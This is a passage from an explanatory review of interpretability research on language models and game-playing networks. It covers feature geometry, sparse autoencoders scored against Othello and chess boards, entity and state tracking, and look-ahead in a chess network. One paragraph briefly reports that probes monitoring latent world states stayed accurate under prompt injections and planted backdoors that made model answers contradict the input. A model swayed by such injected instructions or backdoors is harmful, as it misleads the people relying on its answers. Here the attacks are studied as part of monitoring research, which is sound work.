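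GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the questions about days and 10 of those about months right. A large model can evidently have a representation and still fail at a task that seems to require it, much as Othello networks can make illegal moves even when the board can be read from them.

The circle also seems continuous, at least in Mistral. The phrase "very early on Monday" produced a point slightly closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" one closer to Tuesday. This makes it less likely that the model has seven unrelated directions that happen to form a ring.

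These circles contradict the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they don't contradict Olah's second claim, because a circle can still be added to other features. Engels and colleagues found only a few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed the rest.

### A count that changes with every token

The order of the weekdays is fixed, like the position of Paris. The best example so far of a quantity that changes as the text goes on comes from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in text of fixed width, such as old emails or court rulings. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, calculate how much room is left, and compare that with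 the length of the next word. The count rises by the length of each token and resets at each line break.

The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the correct places. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layers recovered the character count accurately (R² = 0.985), which would normally suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

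That conclusion would have been wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe does well because the curve runs roughly in one direction overall. The researchers explain the shape as a compromise. On a single line, 41 and 42 characters would be hard to tell apart, while a separate perpendicular direction for each count would require 150 dimensions.

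The curve also affects what the model writes. In a prompt whose current line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, changing only the curve's six dimensions. This changed whether the model ended the line. Deleting these dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The model has a second curve for the width of the line. Some attention heads in later layers rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset, which a single number would not allow. The match is then strongest when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of this work on openly available models and also found features that peak at particular positions in a line.

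Probing and editing together therefore work on a large model as they did on Othello-GPT, for a quantity the model has to keep up to date. But the model represents this quantity along a curve, as Llama 3.2 does with averages, so an edit that moves far in a straight line would leave the curve. Researchers could hardly have learned this from Othello, because a square has no values between "mine" and "yours".

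### Structure among the board's directions

Even in Othello, a list of separate directions may leave out how those directions are related. The standard linear probe has 192 of them, three for each square, but it doesn't show that "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" concern the same square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tests whether a smaller set of shared parts could produce all 192.

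In this probe, every square s has a vector r of 52 numbers, and each of the three contents c has a vector f of only two. A linear map turns the activation x into a table B(x) with 52 rows and two columns. The score for content c on square s is

score = rₛᵀ B(x) f_c

The vector for "mine" is the same on every square, and the vector for the square D5 is the same whatever occupies it. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed this kind of scheme, called a tensor product representation, to explain how a neural network might attach a role to whatever fills it. A language model has to do something similar in order to distinguish "Anna phoned Ben" from "Ben phoned Anna".

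The new probe was about 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Standard compression reduced the ordinary probe to the same size but cut its accuracy to 85%, so the new probe's smaller size was not just a matter of removing redundant parameters. The vectors for the contents needed both dimensions, one separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating "mine" from "yours", so the state of an Othello square is not, strictly speaking, a one-dimensional feature either.

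The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which the training data never describes. About 60% of the vectors closest to a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with artificial ones that gave every square and content a random direction, distance still explained 24% of the variation, so part of the pattern comes from the statistics of the game and the design of the probe. The layout never changes during a game, so it is a closer match than the discs to a language model's map of cities.

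Edits based on the new probe and edits based on the ordinary directions both changed the predicted moves with almost no errors, even for several discs at once. In both cases, the researchers tried many combinations of edit strengths on every test position, which makes success easier. The results are therefore not evidence that the network itself combines squares and contents in this way, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The probe also requires someone to specify the squares and contents in advance, and nobody could write down the corresponding list for most text.

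### Scoring sparse autoencoders against a known board

Sparse autoencoders avoid that requirement because they learn features without labels. One of these networks rewrites an activation vector as

x ≈ f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + b

where each d is a feature's direction, each f is its strength (zero or positive), and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the error of this approximation and also penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. The method assumes a version of the linear representation hypothesis from the start.

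Sparse autoencoders are hard to judge on a language model because nobody knows which features they should find. In a board game, the features they find can be checked against the known state of the board. In an early attempt, Robert Huben and colleagues reported in *Research Report* (2024) that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network. The network was not the original Othello-GPT, and one reader questioned its quality. The report's author replied to critics that it was a demonstration from a single case.

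*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives a different count for earlier work, 33 of 192, and explains that a success required a single feature to be active nearly every time a square had a certain content, and almost never otherwise. This criterion may be too strict. If D5 and E5 often belong to the same player, one feature for "both are mine" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate features. An autoencoder that learns such combinations could fail the test even if it captures the whole board.

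Karvonen, Wright and colleagues therefore used two scores in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). Both rely on the F1 score, which is high only if a detector is usually right when active and finds most of the cases it should detect. *Coverage* finds the feature with the highest F1 score for each possible fact about the board, then averages those scores. *Reconstruction* labels each feature with every fact that holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is active, then rebuilds the board from the active features' labels and scores the result. The researchers trained over 500 autoencoders for each game, and the table shows the best results.

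| Game and score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Together, the features contain most of the board, although many individual squares have no good feature of their own. The early result therefore depended partly on how the researchers counted. The coverage score for Othello may also be too low. *From States to Dynamics*, which reuses this scoring method, reports that the calculation divides by 192 facts when only 128 can contribute, so no autoencoder can score above 0.667. If the published score of 0.52 has the same problem, the corrected score would be 0.78.

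Linear probes were still more accurate on every measure, as expected, since they are given the answers in training. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) nevertheless argues that autoencoders are the better tool for Othello-GPT because they separate features that combine with one another, while linear probes mainly find whatever helps with classification. These views are compatible because a probe can be better at detecting features researchers already know to look for but worse at discovering new ones.

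Comparing features with the known board state also exposed differences that the usual measures had missed. When researchers have no such reference, they mostly check how many features are active and how well the network still predicts when they replace its activations with the autoencoder's approximation. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on those measures, but the larger ones scored higher when compared with the board.

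### Which design works best?

The usual penalty on feature strength makes features weaker than they should be. Karvonen and colleagues compared two remedies. A *gated* autoencoder decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Their own method, *p-annealing*, keeps the usual design but changes the penalty to

λ Σ fᵢᵖ

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches 0, each term approaches 1 for any active feature, so the penalty comes closer to simply counting active features. On coverage, p-annealing did about as well as the gated design, which needs 50% more computation.

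*From States to Dynamics* compared eight designs on a different task, detecting illegal moves in Othello. Its label-free detector ranked an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one 68% of the time when it used the network's own activations. This rose to about 75% with the features of a gated autoencoder, the best of the eight designs. Several other designs, but not all, also improved on the original activations. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 94% on the same kind of measure.

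The study adjusted the eight autoencoders to have similar numbers of active features, between 184 and 260 per position, before comparing them. At their default settings, they had from about 33 to 1,808, so a difference between two designs could have come from the number of active features alone. Even after this adjustment, the ranking is not purely a comparison of designs, because reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 and three of the autoencoders were trained on rescaled activations.

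Gated autoencoders did well in both studies, but the second study reused five autoencoders from the first, including the gated one, so it does not independently confirm the result. Both studies examined networks that play board games. Karvonen and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their scores and say comparable tests for language remain a significant challenge.

One good reason to doubt that a ranking from Othello would hold for large models is the number of features. Olah describes an autoencoder, trained on a version of Claude, whose 13 million features included some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. It had none for the small coffee shops and street corners there that Claude also knew about. From this he estimates that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found, most of them very rare. The Othello board has 192 facts to find, and nearly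 all come up constantly. A design that recovers common facts well might still be bad at finding rare ones.

Another reason is that context accumulates over a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard training objective for autoencoders assumes that each token's features are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that about the same number are needed at every token. In two pretrained language models, however, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation at the current one. When the activations need more features than the autoencoder is allowed to use, it tends to give neighbouring points quite different sets of features, which hides how they are related.

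Othello also violates the assumption of independence, since most discs stay the same from one move to the next. But a test on Othello would probably understate this problem, because the board always has 64 squares, whereas a story keeps adding people, places and events. Lubana and colleagues propose a method that first predicts as much of each activation as possible from the earlier text, then extracts sparse features only from the remainder. They report that it identifies the boundaries between events in stories and correctly handles sentences whose beginning misleads the reader, both of which cause trouble for existing autoencoders.

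### Finding the right variable in a large model

Linear probes have an advantage in Othello only if researchers know what to label. When Gurnee and colleagues began studying how Claude handles line breaks, they did not know this. They first tried probes and copying activations between prompts, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They made progress when they examined features from a dictionary of ten million, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. These features suggested that the model represents the character count, the line width and the space remaining as separate quantities. Probes then became useful for studying the details.

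Research on Othello-GPT went much the same way, where studying individual neurons pointed researchers to the mine-and-yours labels. In both cases researchers needed a method that did not depend on their own guesses before the simple probe could work.

Sparse features also have drawbacks. Claude's single curve for the character count appeared as ten separate features, each active over part of the range, and researchers had to recognize that they belonged together. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that automatic descriptions of features often missed what the features did in counting.

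Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on Mistral's circle for the days of the week. They found the plane of the circle in layer 8 twice, once with a supervised probe and once from a group of autoencoder features, which are learned without labels. They then used each plane to change the model's answer and measured the old answer's score minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a more successful edit. In layer 8, the probe did slightly better (−2.58 against −2.01). When they applied the same two planes in layer 6, the probe's edit no longer worked (0.03), while the autoencoder's was as strong as before (−2.32).

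## Do large models keep a running record of a changing situation?

Claude's count of characters changes with every token but is a single number, whereas Othello-GPT records the contents of 64 squares at once. The closest equivalent in ordinary language is a text in which several objects change places. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published a test of this kind in 2023, and researchers often use versions of it to study how language models follow such changes.

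The test describes the contents of seven boxes and then changes them. In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2, with one object in each of the other four boxes. Three instructions then put a watch into Box 1, take the jar out of Box 2, and move the apple to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

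A model could do this by updating the contents of every box as it processes the text, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It could also work out the contents of Box 1 only at the last sentence, when it needs them. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

### Probes for every box and for one box

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied three openly available models: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They read the residual stream at the final "the", just before the model names an object. They trained two probes for each of 100 objects. The global probe classified the object as in one of the seven boxes or in none, and the local probe classified it as inside or outside the queried box. In the example, the correct global answer for the clock is Box 2, and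 the correct local answer is "outside". Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so the researchers scored the probes only on the objects present.

In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. If a record like Othello-GPT's existed at this point in the text, the global probes should have detected it.

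The 90% accuracy overstates how well the local probes work. Few of the objects in a text are in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "outside" would also score well. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at an earlier point, where each instruction names its box, to read the contents of that box at that moment. Those probes were 88% accurate, but they found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their positive answers were correct. The contents of a box seem to become readable mainly once the box is queried. But the researchers checked the earlier point only in the last layer, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers, where edits to game networks work best.

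CodeLlama-13B was also bad at the task. With the kind of prompt used for the probes, it listed the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after a single instruction affecting that box. Llama-3.1-70B reached 91.3% after a single instruction with two solved examples in the prompt, but the probes used prompts without examples. Because CodeLlama-13B usually failed to list the contents, it was not the best model to probe for a record of them.

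Once it reaches the question, the model might still apply the instructions one after another in successive layers. Box 1 would first hold the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each of these stages, using only texts that the model had completed correctly. If the layers worked through the instructions in order, the earlier stages should be easiest to read in the earlier layers. This was not the case in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B, so the models apparently gather all the relevant instructions at about the same depth.

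### Tags that link a name to an object

To answer without a running record, a model still has to know which words belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark related words with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. They studied LLaMA-30B on short texts that place one person in the capital of France, say, and another in the capital of Thailand, and then ask where one of them lives. According to their hypothesis, the activation vector for a country is a sum:

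z = f(country) + b(k)

Here f depends only on the country, and b(k) is the tag for the first or second pair in the text. The vector for a person is a similar sum, with a matching tag.

To test this, the researchers estimated the average difference between the two country tags, added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. If the tags link people to countries, the model should now match each person with the other country. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. When the researchers also swapped the people's tags, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

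*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how models use such tags to retrieve an answer. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model answers using a *lookback*, in which it copies the same tag to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier word beside some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is at a later word, where that information is needed. Attention gives a high weight to positions where the address matches the pointer, and brings the payload forward.

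These stories require two lookbacks in a row. The first lookback uses the tags for the character and the container to find whether the right drink is mentioned first or second in the story. The second lookback uses that position to fetch the drink's name.

In Llama-3-70B, the researchers separated the two steps by copying activations at the last token from another story into the original. The correct answer was coffee, the second drink, in the original story and tea, the first drink, in the other. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to tea, so the model had fetched the name by then. Copying them from between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the original story, which was not the correct answer for either story. These activations therefore carried "the first drink" rather than a drink's name. The researchers also found lookbacks in Llama-3.1-405B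 and Qwen2.5-14B.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they cannot predict which question will come later in a text. Storing an address with each detail takes less computation than preparing an answer to every possible question.

Order in the text is an unreliable tag in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. When a text contained 20 groups of related words, the order tag controlled the answer for groups near the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the behavior of the model studied most closely. There the models relied more on two other signals, one matching the name in the question and one pointing directly at the answer. A combination of all three reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Othello-GPT has less need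 for such a mixture because D5 is the same square in every game and can have its own permanent direction, whereas a language model has to create tags for whatever people and boxes a text introduces.

### Reading statements out of the tags

Tags also make it possible to read whole facts from a model's activations. The probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) first identify words such as "Greg" and "nurse" from each word's activations, then check whether their tags match. If they do, the probe outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Although trained only on simple English templates, the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

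The probes were sometimes more accurate than the models' answers. Feng and colleagues tested prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input), planted backdoors, and texts that trigger gender bias. In all three settings, the models' answers contradicted the text, while the statements the probes decoded stayed true to it. Similarly, chess networks can make illegal moves even when an almost correct board is readable from their activations. But the propositional probes read facts stated in the text, such as someone's job, whereas the board in a chess network is the result of many moves.

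*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported something closer to a running record. It found that linear probes on the internal representations of two early language models, BART and T5, could read the current properties and relations of things described in a text. Changing these representations predictably altered the text the models produced. BART and T5 each have an encoder, in which the vector for a word can draw on later sentences as well as earlier ones. The vector for an early mention of a box can therefore include information about what happens to the box later. This is impossible in models such as CodeLlama or GPT, which attend only to earlier words, so the 2021 result does not necessarily conflict with the newer ones.

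### Putting, removing and swapping

Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B handles an added object much as it handles one in the opening description. In the example, the peach and the watch are both linked to Box 1, and when the last sentence names Box 1, attention heads search the earlier text for each object. The two searches start in largely different heads, but both send the object's position to the last token through the same part of the residual stream. However, in texts with one added object, the model usually named only the original contents or only the new object.

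Removal is harder to explain, since the model has nothing to look up. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the removed object with a tag that lowers its ranking among possible answers. They could read this tag at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing it at the word "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the tag that affects the answer applies to the jar in general rather than specifically to the jar in Box 2. This shortcut gives the right answer in the standard test because there is only one of each object.

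The researchers therefore predicted that the models would fail when the box mattered, and wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations. The table shows how often the answer omitted an object it should have included.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
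| The text removes an object and then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a slightly unfair test, since a person might also assume the wrong box number was a mistake and remove the object anyway. The second situation doesn't have this ambiguity. When a model failed in either situation, erasing the tag restored the object in 59% to 74% of cases, so the tag was probably the main cause. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed in the third situation, which requires the model to take into account the order of the two instructions. A tag that blocks an object for the rest of the text cannot explain this, so the larger model must have another way to handle order.

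A swap is a better match for a board game than adding or removing an object, because it changes the contents of boxes without naming them. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave four models texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction swaps the contents of R and S. A question then asks what is in Box R. The model could update both boxes at the swap. Or it could leave the rabbit and the sock tagged as they were and redirect the search when the question comes:

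ρ(k) = j if k = i, i if k = j, and k otherwise

where i and j are the tags of the two swapped boxes and k is the tag of the box in the question. If R has tag 0 and S has tag 1, a question about R leads to tag 1, and the model retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it.

The experiments support the second account. Information about the sock travelled from its first mention to the end of the text without passing through either box. Copying activations at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about one box, while copying them at the final colon, just before the answer, had a stronger effect on the answers about all three. If the model had fully updated its record at the swap, copying activations at the full stop should have had a much larger effect.

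Oh and Demberg then looked for the circuit responsible. In Gemma-2-9B, they kept the outputs of 38 of the 672 attention heads and replaced the rest with averages. The model still ranked the correct object first in 89% of new texts. The whole model did so in 100%, and randomly chosen sets of 38 heads did so in 34%, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects. They found similar circuits, with 40 to 83 heads, in Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, though the Llama models match tags in a somewhat different way. Most of these texts contained a single swap, and a few added a second swap as a distraction.

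### Models trained to output the state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a different method in models they had trained specifically to follow changes. The GPT-2 and Pythia models, many of them already pretrained on text, had to output the order of three or five objects after every shuffle in a sequence of 100.

These models merged neighbouring shuffles layer by layer, much like the shortcut that Bingbin Liu and colleagues had described. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the shuffles. In the most successful models, the activation at position t after layer l held roughly the combined effect of the most recent shuffles:

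h(t, l) ≈ a(t − 2ˡ + 1) … a(t)

Each layer therefore doubles the number of shuffles covered. The researchers inferred this from two tests. In the first, they used linear probes to read the final order, and the longest sequence for which this worked grew exponentially with each layer. In the second, they changed the first shuffle, then restored the original activations over a growing stretch from the start of the sequence. The stretch they had to restore also grew exponentially with depth.

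Other models first computed whether the number of two-object swaps was even or odd, which halves the possible orders, and then worked out the rest in a similar way. They tended to fail on shorter sequences than the first group did. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

The task required these models to output the order after every shuffle, so finding the order in their activations is not evidence that a record emerges on its own. The important result is that a pretrained transformer can learn to compute the order by combining many changes across its layers. The lack of step-by-step updating in Tang's models therefore does not come from a general inability of language models to do this.

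Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the text. Their instructions name every object added, removed or moved, so the answer always appears in the text, whereas a list of Othello moves never gives the colour of a disc.

Oh and Demberg's results suggest this cannot be the whole explanation. Their swap instruction names only the boxes, much as a chess move written "f1b5" names only squares, and the models still did not make the update until the question. But one swap adds only one step to the search, whereas searching back through 100 shuffles would take up to 100 steps. The training also differs, because Li, Guo and Andreas rewarded their models for having the right order at every position, as Othello training rewards a network for having the board state available at every move. Predicting ordinary text seldom requires the complete state of a situation after each sentence.

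### Long chains of changes in late-2026 models

If language models mostly look back for the relevant sentence, they should do well when a single sentence determines the answer and badly when every earlier change matters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests for this difference using variables instead of boxes. The researchers rewrite sequences that include swaps with simpler changes, keeping the number of variables and the places where changes occur the same.

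| Kind of change | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None after the first assignment | x is always 4 | any statement of the value |
| New value | x becomes 2 | the last statement of the value |
| Change to the old value | x increases by 5 | the whole series of changes to x |
| Swap | x and y exchange values | changes to every variable involved in the swaps |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to give the final values. All four did well on the first two kinds. On the last two, their scores declined as the sequences grew and fell to chance on inputs of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. They could therefore follow dependent changes over shorter sequences, which they could not have done just by retrieving one sentence. The benchmark scores only answers, so it cannot show whether the models used lookbacks, combined changes across layers or did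 something else.

Smaller models failed much sooner. Two versions of Olmo 3 with seven billion weights were about 90% accurate when variables received new values, but on swaps they did no better than guessing among five options, even in the shortest sequences, which had eight changes. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the same problem was written. Small models could be nearly perfect when the text resembled a well-known benchmark and close to guessing when it described cells in a spreadsheet.

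Special training did not solve the problem for small transformers. In the StateBench experiments, transformers with 275 million weights trained on sequences of up to 256 changes but did not fully learn the swaps, even at those lengths. Recurrent models of the same size learned them perfectly at those lengths.

### Chess from the list of moves

Chess allows a more direct comparison with game-trained transformers, because researchers can give a general-purpose model the same input. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) does this in its Blindfold mode, where a model receives only the earlier moves, as a conversation, and has to choose the next one. In other modes, it receives the current position in a standard text code. The table shows how often models from 2025 chose a legal move in the same 1,000 positions when they were not given a list of legal moves.

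| Model | Given the position | Given only the moves |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 66.0% |

Karvonen's larger chess network, given only the preceding moves, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A 2025 model whose training text included chess games was far less reliable than this small network, which was trained only on chess. The test positions differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

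The first four models in the table reason at length before answering, and all lost accuracy when they had to reconstruct the board. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the position in writing and had trouble in long games. The other four models lost no accuracy. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 mostly continued from the latest move and seemed to be guessing, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared to reconstruct the board without writing much.

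The quality of the moves only partly supports this reading. Without the position, the share of GPT-4.1's moves that a strong chess program ranked among the top three fell from 29.3% to 20.2%, as expected if the model was guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share stayed at about 18%, but Qwen3's did not fall either. Another possible reason these models managed as well without the position is that games are often recorded as lists of moves, whereas the code for a position packs the whole board into one line that the model has to decode.

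A model can choose a legal move without knowing the whole board, so asking for the full position after a series of moves is a stricter test. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes such questions, which give a starting position and up to 15 further moves. They belong to a group of questions about basic rules, on which GPT-5 scored 97% when it could reason at length. On harder questions, it still sometimes misplaced a knight or referred to pieces that were not there, and adding a plain list of the pieces to the prompt improved results considerably. *ChessQA* also reports that PGN2FEN, a May 2025 test that asks for the exact position after a list of moves, exposed failures to reconstruct the board in long games.

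### Silent and written tracking

Unlike Othello-GPT, a language model can write down intermediate positions. When it does, its score reflects both internal and written tracking. GPT-5 answered 79.3% of all ChessQA questions correctly with extended reasoning, writing about 9,100 tokens per question, and 44.0% without it. The lower score does not measure internal tracking alone, because the model still wrote about 1,200 tokens per question.

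ChessArena's Bullet mode comes closer, since it rejects any answer that contains reasoning. In this mode, GPT-4.1 chose a legal move 74.0% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75.2%, slightly more often than when they could reason first. But Bullet mode gives the model the current position, so it tests whether the model can apply the rules without written reasoning, not whether it can keep track of the board.

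The clearest evidence on silent tracking comes from the box experiments, in which the model has to answer immediately. Three of Oh and Demberg's four models answered at least 99% of questions about a single swap correctly. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's exact contents in 91.3% of cases after one change to that box and 57.3% after seven. So these models could track a few changes silently, but less reliably as changes accumulated.

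The studies of mechanisms all used openly available models, because researchers needed access to the activations. Most of these models had fewer than 100 billion weights, and the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024. Late-2026 models may track more changes silently than these did. If they do, researchers would need access to their activations to find out whether they use better lookbacks or a record that covers the whole situation.

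Writing gives a model more successive steps, and it may also make retrieval easier. Tang and colleagues found that one of the signals marking a removal weakened steadily as more instructions followed. They suggest that written reasoning helps partly by reducing the amount of text over which such signals have to last. But writing does not guarantee an accurate record. In ChessArena's Blindfold games, reasoning models' illegal moves came after longer conversations than their legal moves did, and DeepSeek-R1, which tried to write out the board, made a legal move less than half the time.

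## Does look-ahead in game-playing networks tell us about planning in language models?

A record of the board describes the current position, but to choose a good move, a player also has to consider what may follow. Similarly, a poet writing a rhyming couplet has to think ahead to the rhyme that ends the second line. Researchers have therefore searched the activations of game-playing networks and language models for information about future moves or words.

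### Look-ahead, search and written reasoning

A forward pass is a single run of an input through a network's layers, ending in one set of predictions. A network looks ahead within a forward pass if it computes something about a later move or word and the result affects its current output. As with board states, a probe can establish only that the network computes this information, not that it affects the output.

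Chess programs usually look ahead by search. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a neural network with a search program that tries out moves and runs the network on the resulting positions. The network suggests which moves to explore and predicts the game's result from each position (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). The search program spends more time on moves that do well and plays the one it has visited most. It keeps an explicit list of branches, each with an estimated value.

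A language model can also compare moves in writing, using many forward passes. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to Leela's network and had it analyse the positions after its top candidate moves. The model combined these analyses into an explanation of which move was best. The researchers then trained it to write that explanation directly. Over seven rounds its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison takes place in the training procedure and the text, so the result does not show whether a single forward pass can compare moves.

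A network might also have a plan without searching for it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. By these definitions, a network that recognised a familiar combination and recalled how it continues would have a plan but would not have searched.

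### Future moves inside Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that takes a single position and assigns a probability to each legal move. Each of the 64 squares is a token with its own activations, so researchers can test where the network stores information about a particular move.

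Many positions need no calculation, so the researchers selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning line. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network assigned any of the winner's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela assigned any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results apply only to difficult, forcing positions like these.

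In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight never goes to h4.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move for a reason the weaker network mostly missed. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board into the run on the original, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Copying the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's target,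 the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

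Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from moving information out of the third move's target square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking other pieces' heads had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what the piece could do after reaching that square.

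Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe with the same form as an attention head. Given the first move's target square t, it scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h is a square's activation vector and U, V and c come from training the probe. It found the correct square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

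The evidence of look-ahead does not extend to the opponent's reply, the second move. Copying the activations for that move's target square had no comparable effect when the square differed from the first move's target. The replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, but a player calculating in less forcing positions has to consider the opponent's replies.

### Longer lines and two good moves

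*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only somewhat better than on a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth move's square, but its importance depended on the pattern of moves. It mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, and it hardly mattered when the player's next move was to the square the opponent had just entered. The same patterns applied at different points in a line, so the mechanism is specialised for certain kinds of tactics rather than for particular points in the line.

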